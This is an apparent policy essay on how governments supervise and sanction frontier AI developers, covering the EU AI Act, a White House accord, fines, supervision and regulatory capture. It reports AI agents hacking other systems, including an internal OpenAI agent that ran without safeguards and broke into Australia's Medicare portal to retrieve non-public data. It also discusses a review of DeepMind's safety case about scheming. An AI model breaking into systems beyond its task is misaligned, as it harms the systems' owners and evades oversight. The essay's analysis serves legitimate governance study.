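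For minor violations, the agency could also choose at random between a fine and a warning. With four groups, as in the police study, researchers could test whether fairness matters more to firms that are fined, and whether a fair fine improves compliance more than an ordinary warning. One objection is that fining only some of the firms with the same violation is inconsistent, and managers who found out might reasonably think the whole procedure unfair.

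Different inspectors, who don't know which group a firm was in, should measure compliance later on an unannounced visit. Injury or pollution records would be a useful check on their findings. Managers should also say how fair they found the first inspection and how likely they think the agency is to catch a future violation. The second question matters because an inspector who listens well may learn more about the factory, so the fairer procedure could unintentionally increase deterrence.

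Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 60% of firms comply after an ordinary inspection and fair treatment raises this to 65%. Researchers would need about 1,470 firms in each group, or nearly 3,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the effect were ten points, about 700 firms in total would be enough. Both figures assume that researchers can assign the procedure firm by firm. If each inspector used only one of the two procedures, the trial would need more firms, because differences between inspectors would make the estimated effect less precise.

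This is a lot of inspections, but agencies have allowed large trials before. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a multi-site trial of federal inspections at workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. The same three researchers ran it after the Californian study.

The agency could then cut later inspections for a random half of the firms in each group, and tell those firms about the cut. If fair treatment works through legitimacy, the improvement in compliance should continue after inspections are cut. If the improvement disappears, the fairer procedure probably worked by making firms expect closer supervision.

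## How do governments deal with frontier AI developers today?

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Until recently, governments mostly relied on these companies' promises to be careful. This approach became harder to defend in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by browsing the web and running code) broke into other people's computers. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

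By December 2026, governments were using a mixture of voluntary cooperation, legal duties and sanctions:

| Government | Voluntary cooperation | Legal duties | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Safety accord, testing before release | No general safety law for frontier models | Existing consumer protection law |
| California and New York | | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents | Fines |
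| European Union | Code of practice | Document models; assess risks and report incidents for the most advanced | Fines, restriction or recall of models |
| United Kingdom | Testing by agreement | No frontier AI statute | None specific to frontier AI |
| Australia | Companies choose whether to report incidents | Planned for 2027 | Planned for 2027 |

### Voluntary cooperation

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the US government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The order doesn't let the government approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

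In August, the White House finished a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, but it still hadn't published the framework more than a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). This secrecy stops outsiders from checking whether the government treats all developers alike, though it may be sensible for the details of hacking tests.

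On 29 September the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent auditor then assesses it. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

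Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single way of testing. One company could therefore pass an audit that another would fail. The White House met the companies on 3 December and announced deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committee review compliance by then.

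Nobody can enforce these promises directly. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The signatories accept that turning the steps into law may make sense later. The kind of self-regulation Ayres and Braithwaite proposed depends on the threat of stricter rules. This threat is weak in the United States because the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation.

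The accord closely resembles one that President Biden agreed with many of the same companies in 2023. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, identifies one advance, a commitment to embed outside experts who can blow the whistle. He doubts that voluntary promises are enough, and argues that other dangerous industries can't regulate themselves, citing Boeing, which he says can't certify its own planes as ready to fly. The contrast with aviation is smaller than he suggests, because the FAA lets Boeing issue some of its own final certificates. But the FAA can withdraw that permission, and no American agency has similar power over AI developers.

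Britain also relies on cooperation. No British statute deals specifically with frontier AI, and the AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models by agreement with the developers. Sanger calls the institute far larger and more powerful than its American counterpart. The institute's influence comes from its expertise and from access that developers could in principle withdraw.

### Legal duties and outside checks

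The European Union has gone furthest in making safety a legal duty. Under its AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must also test them for weaknesses, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. These risks include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

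These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, companies could sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, though signing doesn't exempt them from the law. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

Signing the code changes how the Commission supervises a company. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and that it might take their commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Commission will know less about what the company is doing. Tax authorities offer large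 companies a similar bargain.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives the date as 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives 24 August. In some requests, the Commission asked leading developers about security, independent testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

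The AI Office seems to have talked with firms first and then made formal demands of those that didn't take part, much as the enforcement pyramid recommends. However, those firms also hadn't published their summaries, so it isn't clear how much a firm's willingness to talk affected the Office's decision.

It is also unclear whether the requests were binding. Mondaq describes them as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Companies that receive a simple request about certain other AI systems don't have to answer, though they risk a fine if they answer misleadingly. For general-purpose models, the Act lets the Commission demand documents and evaluate the model if the answers are inadequate.

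Some American states have also imposed legal duties on frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must explain how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to hire an auditor. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

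### Sanctions

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market or fine its provider, as Stan explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If its managers put the chance of that fine at 5%, the expected cost would be €30 million.

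Asked about the hacking incidents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for developers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that recall is the severest measure in the Act, and that the Commission had not publicly raised it over specific incidents before. At the same time, the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic and was building secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

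In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is relying on older consumer protection law. On 14 October it sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC wanted documents about incidents and safeguards, and some marketing material. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI at about the same time, alleging it broke consumer protection laws.

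Consumer law can make voluntary promises partly enforceable, because the FTC can pursue a company whose safety claims mislead its customers. It is less suited to incidents that harm another company or a foreign government.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Engadget says the group is aimed more at American leadership in AI than at regulation, though Baker Botts reports that it will consider how to apply existing liability law to AI companies. There is an obvious risk of regulatory capture when the same official investigates an industry and helps it stay ahead.

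### What developers say about fairness

Developers often object to what the rules require, which is different from complaining about how a regulator treats them. When Meta refused to sign the EU's code in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Google signed the whole code but said it was worried about delays and the exposure of trade secrets.

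Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was much happier with the White House accord, which he called "a significant positive step". One difference is that the accord carries no penalties.

Another complaint is that rules differ from state to state. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed California's bill that September. It argued that without such a law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. Like the honest tannery owner, Anthropic was demanding fairness between competitors.

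Complaints about the regulator's conduct are easiest to find in a dispute over EU procedure. The European Commission published draft rules for evaluating models and fining their providers. CCIA Europe, the technology industry's trade association, responded in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), and several of its objections match facets of procedural justice. The Commission adopted the final rules three months later as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

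| CCIA Europe's objection to the draft | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| Providers have only 14 days to answer preliminary findings, and need at least four weeks | At least 21 days |
| Providers can't formally object to an outside expert who lacks neutrality or expertise | Providers may submit reasoned concerns about an expert |
| The Commission can take urgent measures against a model without hearing the provider | The power remains, and the article that grants it doesn't require a hearing first |
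| The Commission can make providers switch off the logs that record its access | The power remains, but only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require |
| The Commission can reopen a closed case at any time | It can still reopen cases, but the text now lists grounds such as misleading information |

The industry therefore got some of what it wanted, though other groups may have asked for the same changes. The most serious remaining complaint is the lack of a hearing, because the urgent measures include keeping a model off the market. To impose them, the Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the provider appears to have broken the law. But a hearing could take weeks, and the measures are meant for cases where waiting might cause serious damage.

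CCIA Europe wrote its response before the Commission had any enforcement powers, so its claims of unfairness were predictions. The response is also a lobbying document, and a trade association may call a rule unfair just because its members would find it expensive. Confidential surveys like those of Dutch tax managers would better show what people in these companies believe.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

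OpenAI's dealings with the Australian government over a Medicare breach are unusually well documented, because the country's parliament received almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about them in November 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses these messages to reconstruct what happened.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, OpenAI was running an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from a government health institute and failed, so it turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It retrieved some non-public data, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file there.

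OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It then waited 29 days before telling anyone in the Australian government. At 2.42am on 10 September, it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for reports of security flaws. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, and offered to brief the agency's security team.

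The government was slow too. Services Australia's security staff didn't see the email until the next afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident's impact as "low" and took the portal offline. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The prime minister's office didn't hear about the incident until 19 September, nine days after the email arrived.

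Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month and said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. His deputy had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, about a week before the government formally learned of the breach.

Altman declined to appear at a parliamentary committee hearing on 6 October, so OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon began with an apology, saying, "Our response here was not good enough." He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, and had learned to tell people sooner, even with partial information.

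Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also accepted the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't reported it. He said OpenAI would welcome a mandatory reporting law. Anthropic told the committee that it would too, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. These statements make it harder for the companies to oppose such a law, but they are weak evidence of how either would behave under one, because an executive apologising to angry politicians has good reason to sound cooperative.

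OpenAI has faced no penalty from Australia. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, but Albanese avoided the question when a journalist asked him whether it had.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that on 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. A new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The government will also consider making it a crime for a developer not to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. It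 expects to publish more details by the end of 2026 and introduce legislation in 2027.

HeadTopics reports that companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties. American pilots who report their own mistakes have had similar protection for decades. As of November, the government had not said how quickly a company would have to report.

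## Which findings carry over to frontier AI developers?

No published study appears to have examined whether frontier AI developers comply better when they think their regulators treat them fairly. Until recently there was little compliance to study, because the main legal duties on these companies began in August 2025 or later. Any claim about how they would respond to fair treatment is therefore an inference from research on nursing homes, mines, tax offices and other settings.

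The nearest evidence comes from people who work on AI in general. Seven of the people interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) thought that fines and orders to stop an activity were at least somewhat helpful in policing companies, and ten complained that companies lacked accountability. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, reports that staff often point to regulatory risk when they ask their employers to invest in responsible AI. This works particularly well in organisations with established legal and compliance departments. Directors of nursing similarly used inspectors to get repairs that head office had refused to pay for. Legal duties probably help safety staff win arguments inside a company, but that effect is different from the effect of fair treatment by the regulator.

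### Proposals for supervising developers

Some writers have applied responsive regulation to AI in general. Observer Research Foundation's *Moving Horizons* (2024) argues for a responsive, risk-based framework. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) recommends five tasks from Black and Baldwin's work: detect violations, develop a response, enforce it, assess whether it worked, and change it if necessary.

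Proposals for frontier developers borrow more from banking. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a version close to the enforcement pyramid. The law would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff. They would start with informal guidance and, only if necessary, order changes, delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Companies that were open with supervisors could expect lighter oversight.

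In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal and where that goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion.

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on his work, proposes assigning a permanent team to each developer. The team would first check how the company manages risk, then investigate further if something looked wrong, for instance by trying to replicate a surprising safety test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that access to the latest AI chips could depend on taking part, as an incentive.

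Other proposals rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that developers build safety cases into the safety policies they already publish. If developers also needed a regulator to approve the safety case, this would resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation.

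In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" from industries such as nuclear power without much of the method. In those industries, a safety case follows a system from design to retirement. The AI versions mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues warn that the result could be "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise for rubber-stamping decisions. They want to repair safety cases, whereas Greenblatt, another critic they discuss, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

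Some people also resist giving government the main role. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes private governance instead, though it accepts that any sound system must make developers bear at least some of the cost of the harm they do to others.

### How AI differs from the industries studied

Seven conditions affected how well persuasion and sanctions worked elsewhere. The last column gives the likely effect of each difference on partnership treatment.

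| Condition | Industries studied | Frontier AI | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Often hundreds or thousands | A handful | Helps, because officials can get to know each firm |
| Frequency of contact | Every six weeks in some mines, rare in competition law | Could be continuous | Helps, if governments pay for supervisors |
| Regulator's expertise | Inspectors often came from the trade | Firms know more and pay more | Hurts, because officials depend on firms' explanations |
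| Detecting violations | Partly visible on a visit | Often recorded only in internal logs | Makes openness more valuable, but also makes cheating easier |
| Competition | Varied | Intense | Hurts, because delay helps rivals |
| Harm from one violation | Usually limited | Possibly catastrophic | Hurts, because escalation may come too late |
| Who decides | Often the manager who meets the inspector | Executives and engineers, who may not | Helps only with decisions made by people who deal with the regulator |

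An AI regulator's biggest advantage is that it would have few firms to supervise. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* says that three to six American companies are at the frontier. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had 15 to 20 staff assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At that rate, six AI developers would need 90 to 120 supervisors, which is affordable, especially if the companies pay through fees, as banks usually do. An AI regulator could therefore play a repeated game with developers, which America's workplace safety agency had too few inspectors to do with most employers.

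The repeated game also requires firms to care about future rounds. Firms near bankruptcy often don't, and a very ambitious developer might not either. If its executives think the first company to build a much more powerful system will win nearly everything, a good relationship with the regulator in three years is worth little to them now.

A regulator's lack of expertise is harder to fix than a shortage of staff. AI has no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe, whereas banks and nuclear plants have widely accepted measures of risk. Australian nursing-home inspectors and independent nurses gave nearly identical ratings, so a nursing-home director who disagreed with a rating was probably wrong. But an AI developer who disagrees with a regulator about a safety test may well be right. Some disputes that look like defiance will therefore be honest disagreements, which gives regulators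 a reason to hear the company out before escalating.

An AI regulator would have fewer ways than a nursing home or mine inspector to find problems without the company's help. A nursing home inspector can see a resident lying in wet sheets, but the evidence of a dangerous AI test may be one record among billions. OpenAI found its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal by searching its own records. The mining evidence is therefore especially relevant, because managers who feared prosecution stopped talking to inspectors. Large training runs are harder to hide because they need many scarce chips, so a regulator may be able to tell that a company is training a model, but not how carefully.

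Competition limits what a regulator can achieve by treating firms well. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) predicts that AI firms will respond to rules by reducing their formal exposure, for example by moving functions to another jurisdiction or pushing risks onto users. But when competition is intense, firms also gain more from knowing that their rivals face the same rules.

Dutch companies with a good relationship with the tax authority made fewer errors in income tax, which senior managers handled, but not fewer in VAT, which automated systems processed. Similarly, a regulator's regular meetings with an AI company's chief executive might affect when the company releases a model, but an engineer who runs an internal agent without its usual safeguards may never have met a regulator. Internal controls are more likely to prevent that kind of error, as they did with VAT.

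### Why a fine may not be enough

Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of $50 billion, and obeying a safety rule would delay its next model at a cost of $2 billion. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, as it is for large companies under the EU's AI Act, or $1.5 billion. If there is a 20% chance that the regulator will detect and punish a violation, the expected fine is $0.3 billion. A company that cares only about money would break the rule. It would do so even if punishment were certain, because the $1.5 billion fine is less than the $2 billion cost of obeying.

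*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does the same calculation for India's data protection law and gets the opposite answer. It assumes that compliance costs 10 crore rupees a year (a crore is ten million), the maximum fine is 250 crore, and reputational damage adds another 100 crore. With a 15% chance of a breach and a penalty, breaking the law costs 52.5 crore in expectation, so the firm complies. Even a 3% chance would be enough. The regulator's ability to detect violations therefore matters more than the size of the fine. For the AI developer, the fine is so small that better detection can't make up for it. Reputational damage could, but it would have to reach $8.5 billion at a 20% chance of punishment.

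A ban on selling models can cost a company much more than the maximum fine. The table compares that fine with three-month bans for the same hypothetical company.

| Penalty | Loss if imposed | Expected loss at 20% | Chance needed to outweigh $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion | Impossible |
| Ban covering a quarter of turnover | $3.125 billion | $0.625 billion | 64% |
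| The same ban plus the maximum fine | $4.625 billion | $0.925 billion | 43% |
| Ban covering all turnover | $12.5 billion | $2.5 billion | 16% |

At a 20% chance, only the ban on all sales deters the company, and a regional regulator can't impose it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which models AI oversight on financial regulation, suggests that basic agreement between the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would do a lot to stop firms from moving to wherever the rules are weakest. Such an agreement would also make a wider ban possible.

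These figures treat lost turnover as lost profit. A banned company would save some of the cost of running its models, and if its real loss were half the lost turnover, the expected cost of even the full ban would be only $1.25 billion. But customers might leave for good, which would raise the cost. The calculation assumes that the company responds only to money, as does *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), which designs rules so that a rational provider would expect to lose by entering the market with a non-compliant model.

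For large developers, a fine of this size therefore belongs in the middle of the pyramid. The top has to include the power to keep a model off the market. But a ban on everything a developer sells would also hurt the hospitals, banks and software firms that depend on it, so few would believe a regulator that threatened one over a late incident report. An AI regulator also needs smaller restrictions, like the broadcasting agency in Ayres and Braithwaite's example. It could switch off one risky function, limit who can use a model, or take over the final approval of each release, as the FAA did with Boeing's aircraft.

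Blocking only the new model is particularly useful. If the regulator can force a company it catches to comply, the company pays the $2 billion cost of delay as well as the $1.5 billion fine, so a 57% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If every public release needs approval first, the chance of detecting an unapproved one is close to 100%, because a company can't sell a model to millions of people in secret.

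### Persuasion when one failure could be catastrophic

Baldwin and Black think the regulator may have to start near the top of the enforcement pyramid where one failure could be catastrophic. If a model helped someone release a dangerous virus, a later fine wouldn't help the victims, and the company might not survive to pay it.

*The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits* points out that neither California's AI law nor New York's lets anyone, including regulators, block a release. New York's law forbids releases that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the developer writes its own safety protocol and decides whether a risk is unreasonable.

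Baldwin and Black cite Murphy's argument that regulators should try persuasion first where possible, because firms that see enforcement as fair are more likely to comply voluntarily. In AI, a stronger reason to start with persuasion is that regulators need developers to disclose problems. If developers expect every admission to lead to a ban, they will admit less, and the regulator may miss the warning signs of a catastrophe. Wills adds that many of the most serious risks are still speculative. A government that imposes strict rules now may impose the wrong ones, while supervisors can learn about the technology first.

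Both sides are partly right, because they are often talking about different things. Needing approval before releasing a model is not a punishment. Every new airliner design needs approval, even when the manufacturer has done nothing wrong. Officials can require approval and still be helpful, assume good faith and give the company time to fix a problem. If delay could allow irreversible harm, they should stop the activity before discussing it. For a missing document or a late report, they can start with a phone call.

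Approval would make careful companies wait as long as careless ones, though, and the regulator would have to judge safety without an agreed way to measure it. Regulators can also approve unsafe products, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. A check before release also does little about models that a company uses internally. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* expects the most serious risks to arise there, when developers use their most advanced models for AI research. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal one. To address these risks, the regulator needs regular access during development, which requires some cooperation from the company's staff.

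### Practices a regulator could adopt

A hearing before a decision has the best experimental support. In the Vietnamese trial, a chance to comment made firms more willing to let an expert inspect their factory, and such access would be valuable in itself to an AI regulator. But those firms weren't facing a penalty, and the Australian finding on control could be partly due to chance or bargaining. A company could also use a hearing to stall. In an emergency, the regulator could issue a short temporary order and hear the company within a few days. The EU's rules for urgent measures don't require a hearing beforehand, so a prompt one afterwards would matter more.

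Written reasons and a right of appeal are harder to justify by their effect on compliance, because hardly any nursing-home directors had complained and the researchers found no separate benefit. Both are still worth having, because written reasons let a company correct technical mistakes, which are likely in a field this new, and an appeal protects it from an official with a grudge. The regulator can leave trade secrets out of the published reasons. An appeal shouldn't automatically suspend a safety order, because the company could then release a dangerous model before the appeal was decided.

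Equal treatment of rivals reassures firms that comply, which probably matters more in AI than in most of the industries studied. A supervisor could examine the same issue at every developer at once, such as how each one isolates its agents during tests. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying the law to large developers as companies, instead of to particular models or uses. This would make it harder for a company to escape a rule by redesigning a model to fall just outside it, but a smaller rival could still do the same risky work without being covered.

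Equal treatment is more complicated when firms choose how closely to cooperate. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* reports that signatories of the EU's code of practice now meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that helps them comply. Meta, which refused to sign, could fairly object if members got private advice on what the law requires. It would have less reason to object to extra questions from the Office, which knows less about what Meta is doing.

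Credit for prompt disclosure has to be generous to work. In the invented example, a company that hides a violation faces a 20% chance of a $1.5 billion fine, or an expected fine of $0.3 billion. Reporting makes discovery certain, so the company needs a discount of at least 80% for reporting to be worthwhile. If hiding the violation doubled the fine to $3 billion, the expected fine would rise to $0.6 billion, and a 60% discount on the original fine would be enough. The credit also needs a reporting deadline, like the one for American pilots, or a company could wait as long as OpenAI did over the Medicare breach. The regulator also has to check that the company has fixed the problem, which the FAA failed to do with Southwest Airlines.

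Independent checking would reduce the regulator's dependence on what a company chooses to report. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes one such check. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, partly because this would take the stealth of a highly skilled human. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the argument. They found that the argument didn't define severe harm or make clear where in Google the model would be used.

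They also looked for cases where people had caused great damage without stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes because of a software error. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike case is a good counterexample. It shows that one step in the argument was weaker than it looked, though not that Gemini was dangerous.

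The review took about four person-months, which costs little compared with delaying a model. Four people working full time could do that much work in a month, roughly the longest period that the US government now asks developers to allow for testing. But the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and no access to unpublished engineering documents, and it was unclear whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to release the model. A regulator could require the company to provide the documents and to say whether it had used the safety case.

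If a regulator announced in advance how its penalties escalate, firms would face less of the uncertainty that Wills lists among the drawbacks of supervision. They could also see more easily what the regulator is responding to, which Australian companies under investigation for competition offences rarely seem to have understood. For example, the regulator could state that a late incident report brings a warning, a second brings a fine and outside monitors, and a concealed incident means that every later release needs approval. There is little evidence that this improves behaviour. Companies can also work around anything predictable, so the regulator should publish its penalties but keep the timing and subject of its inspections secret.

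### A few powerful firms and one regulator

Close supervision makes some regulatory problems easier to solve, but *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* concedes that it tends to make regulatory capture worse. Companies can offer officials much better-paid jobs, and because there are so few developers, almost every attractive job in the field is at a company the officials supervise. Officials who spend every week with the same engineers may also come to share their outlook. Supervisors have wide discretion and work largely in secret, so outsiders may not notice when they become lenient.

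Keeping regulators at a distance from firms doesn't prevent capture. The United States has no dedicated AI supervisor, yet Wei, Ezell and colleagues found in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that industry had gained extensive influence over American discussions of AI regulation. A regulator without its own experts has to rely on the industry's. Having only a few firms can also help prevent capture, because each has a reason to complain if the regulator goes easy on a rival.

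As safeguards, banking and nuclear regulators move supervisors to a different firm at least every five years, make them wait before taking a job in the industry, and divide responsibility among overlapping agencies. But rotation means that an official who has learned how one developer works has to start again at another. Overlapping agencies can also make enforcement harder, as Baldwin and Black found in sea fisheries, where several organisations shared responsibility and often had no clear priorities.

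Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy was to include outside groups in negotiations between regulator and firm. This is difficult when the negotiations involve security flaws or dangerous capabilities. But the DeepMind reviewers, who were outsiders, found important gaps using documents the company had published. If developers had to publish their safety cases, with sensitive details removed, other outsiders could check whether the regulator was accepting weak arguments.

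The proposal developers like best is an industry body under federal supervision, similar to FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American securities firms. A writer for Lawfare suggested it in April 2026, and Google adopted the idea in June. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded version, and the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. Such a body could hire people who understand the technology, which government agencies struggle to do, but the companies would be paying the organisation that judges them. Its success would depend on whether the federal supervisor was willing to overrule it and whether Congress gave that supervisor the power to block a release.

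A regulator can abuse its power over developers as well as give it up. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that officials could use safety powers to force companies to cooperate with intelligence services, or to punish companies that are out of political favour. It also notes how quickly American policy changed when the government replaced its executive order on AI with a deregulatory one. A developer that expects the rules to change after the next election has less reason to build a relationship with the regulator, however fair the current officials are.
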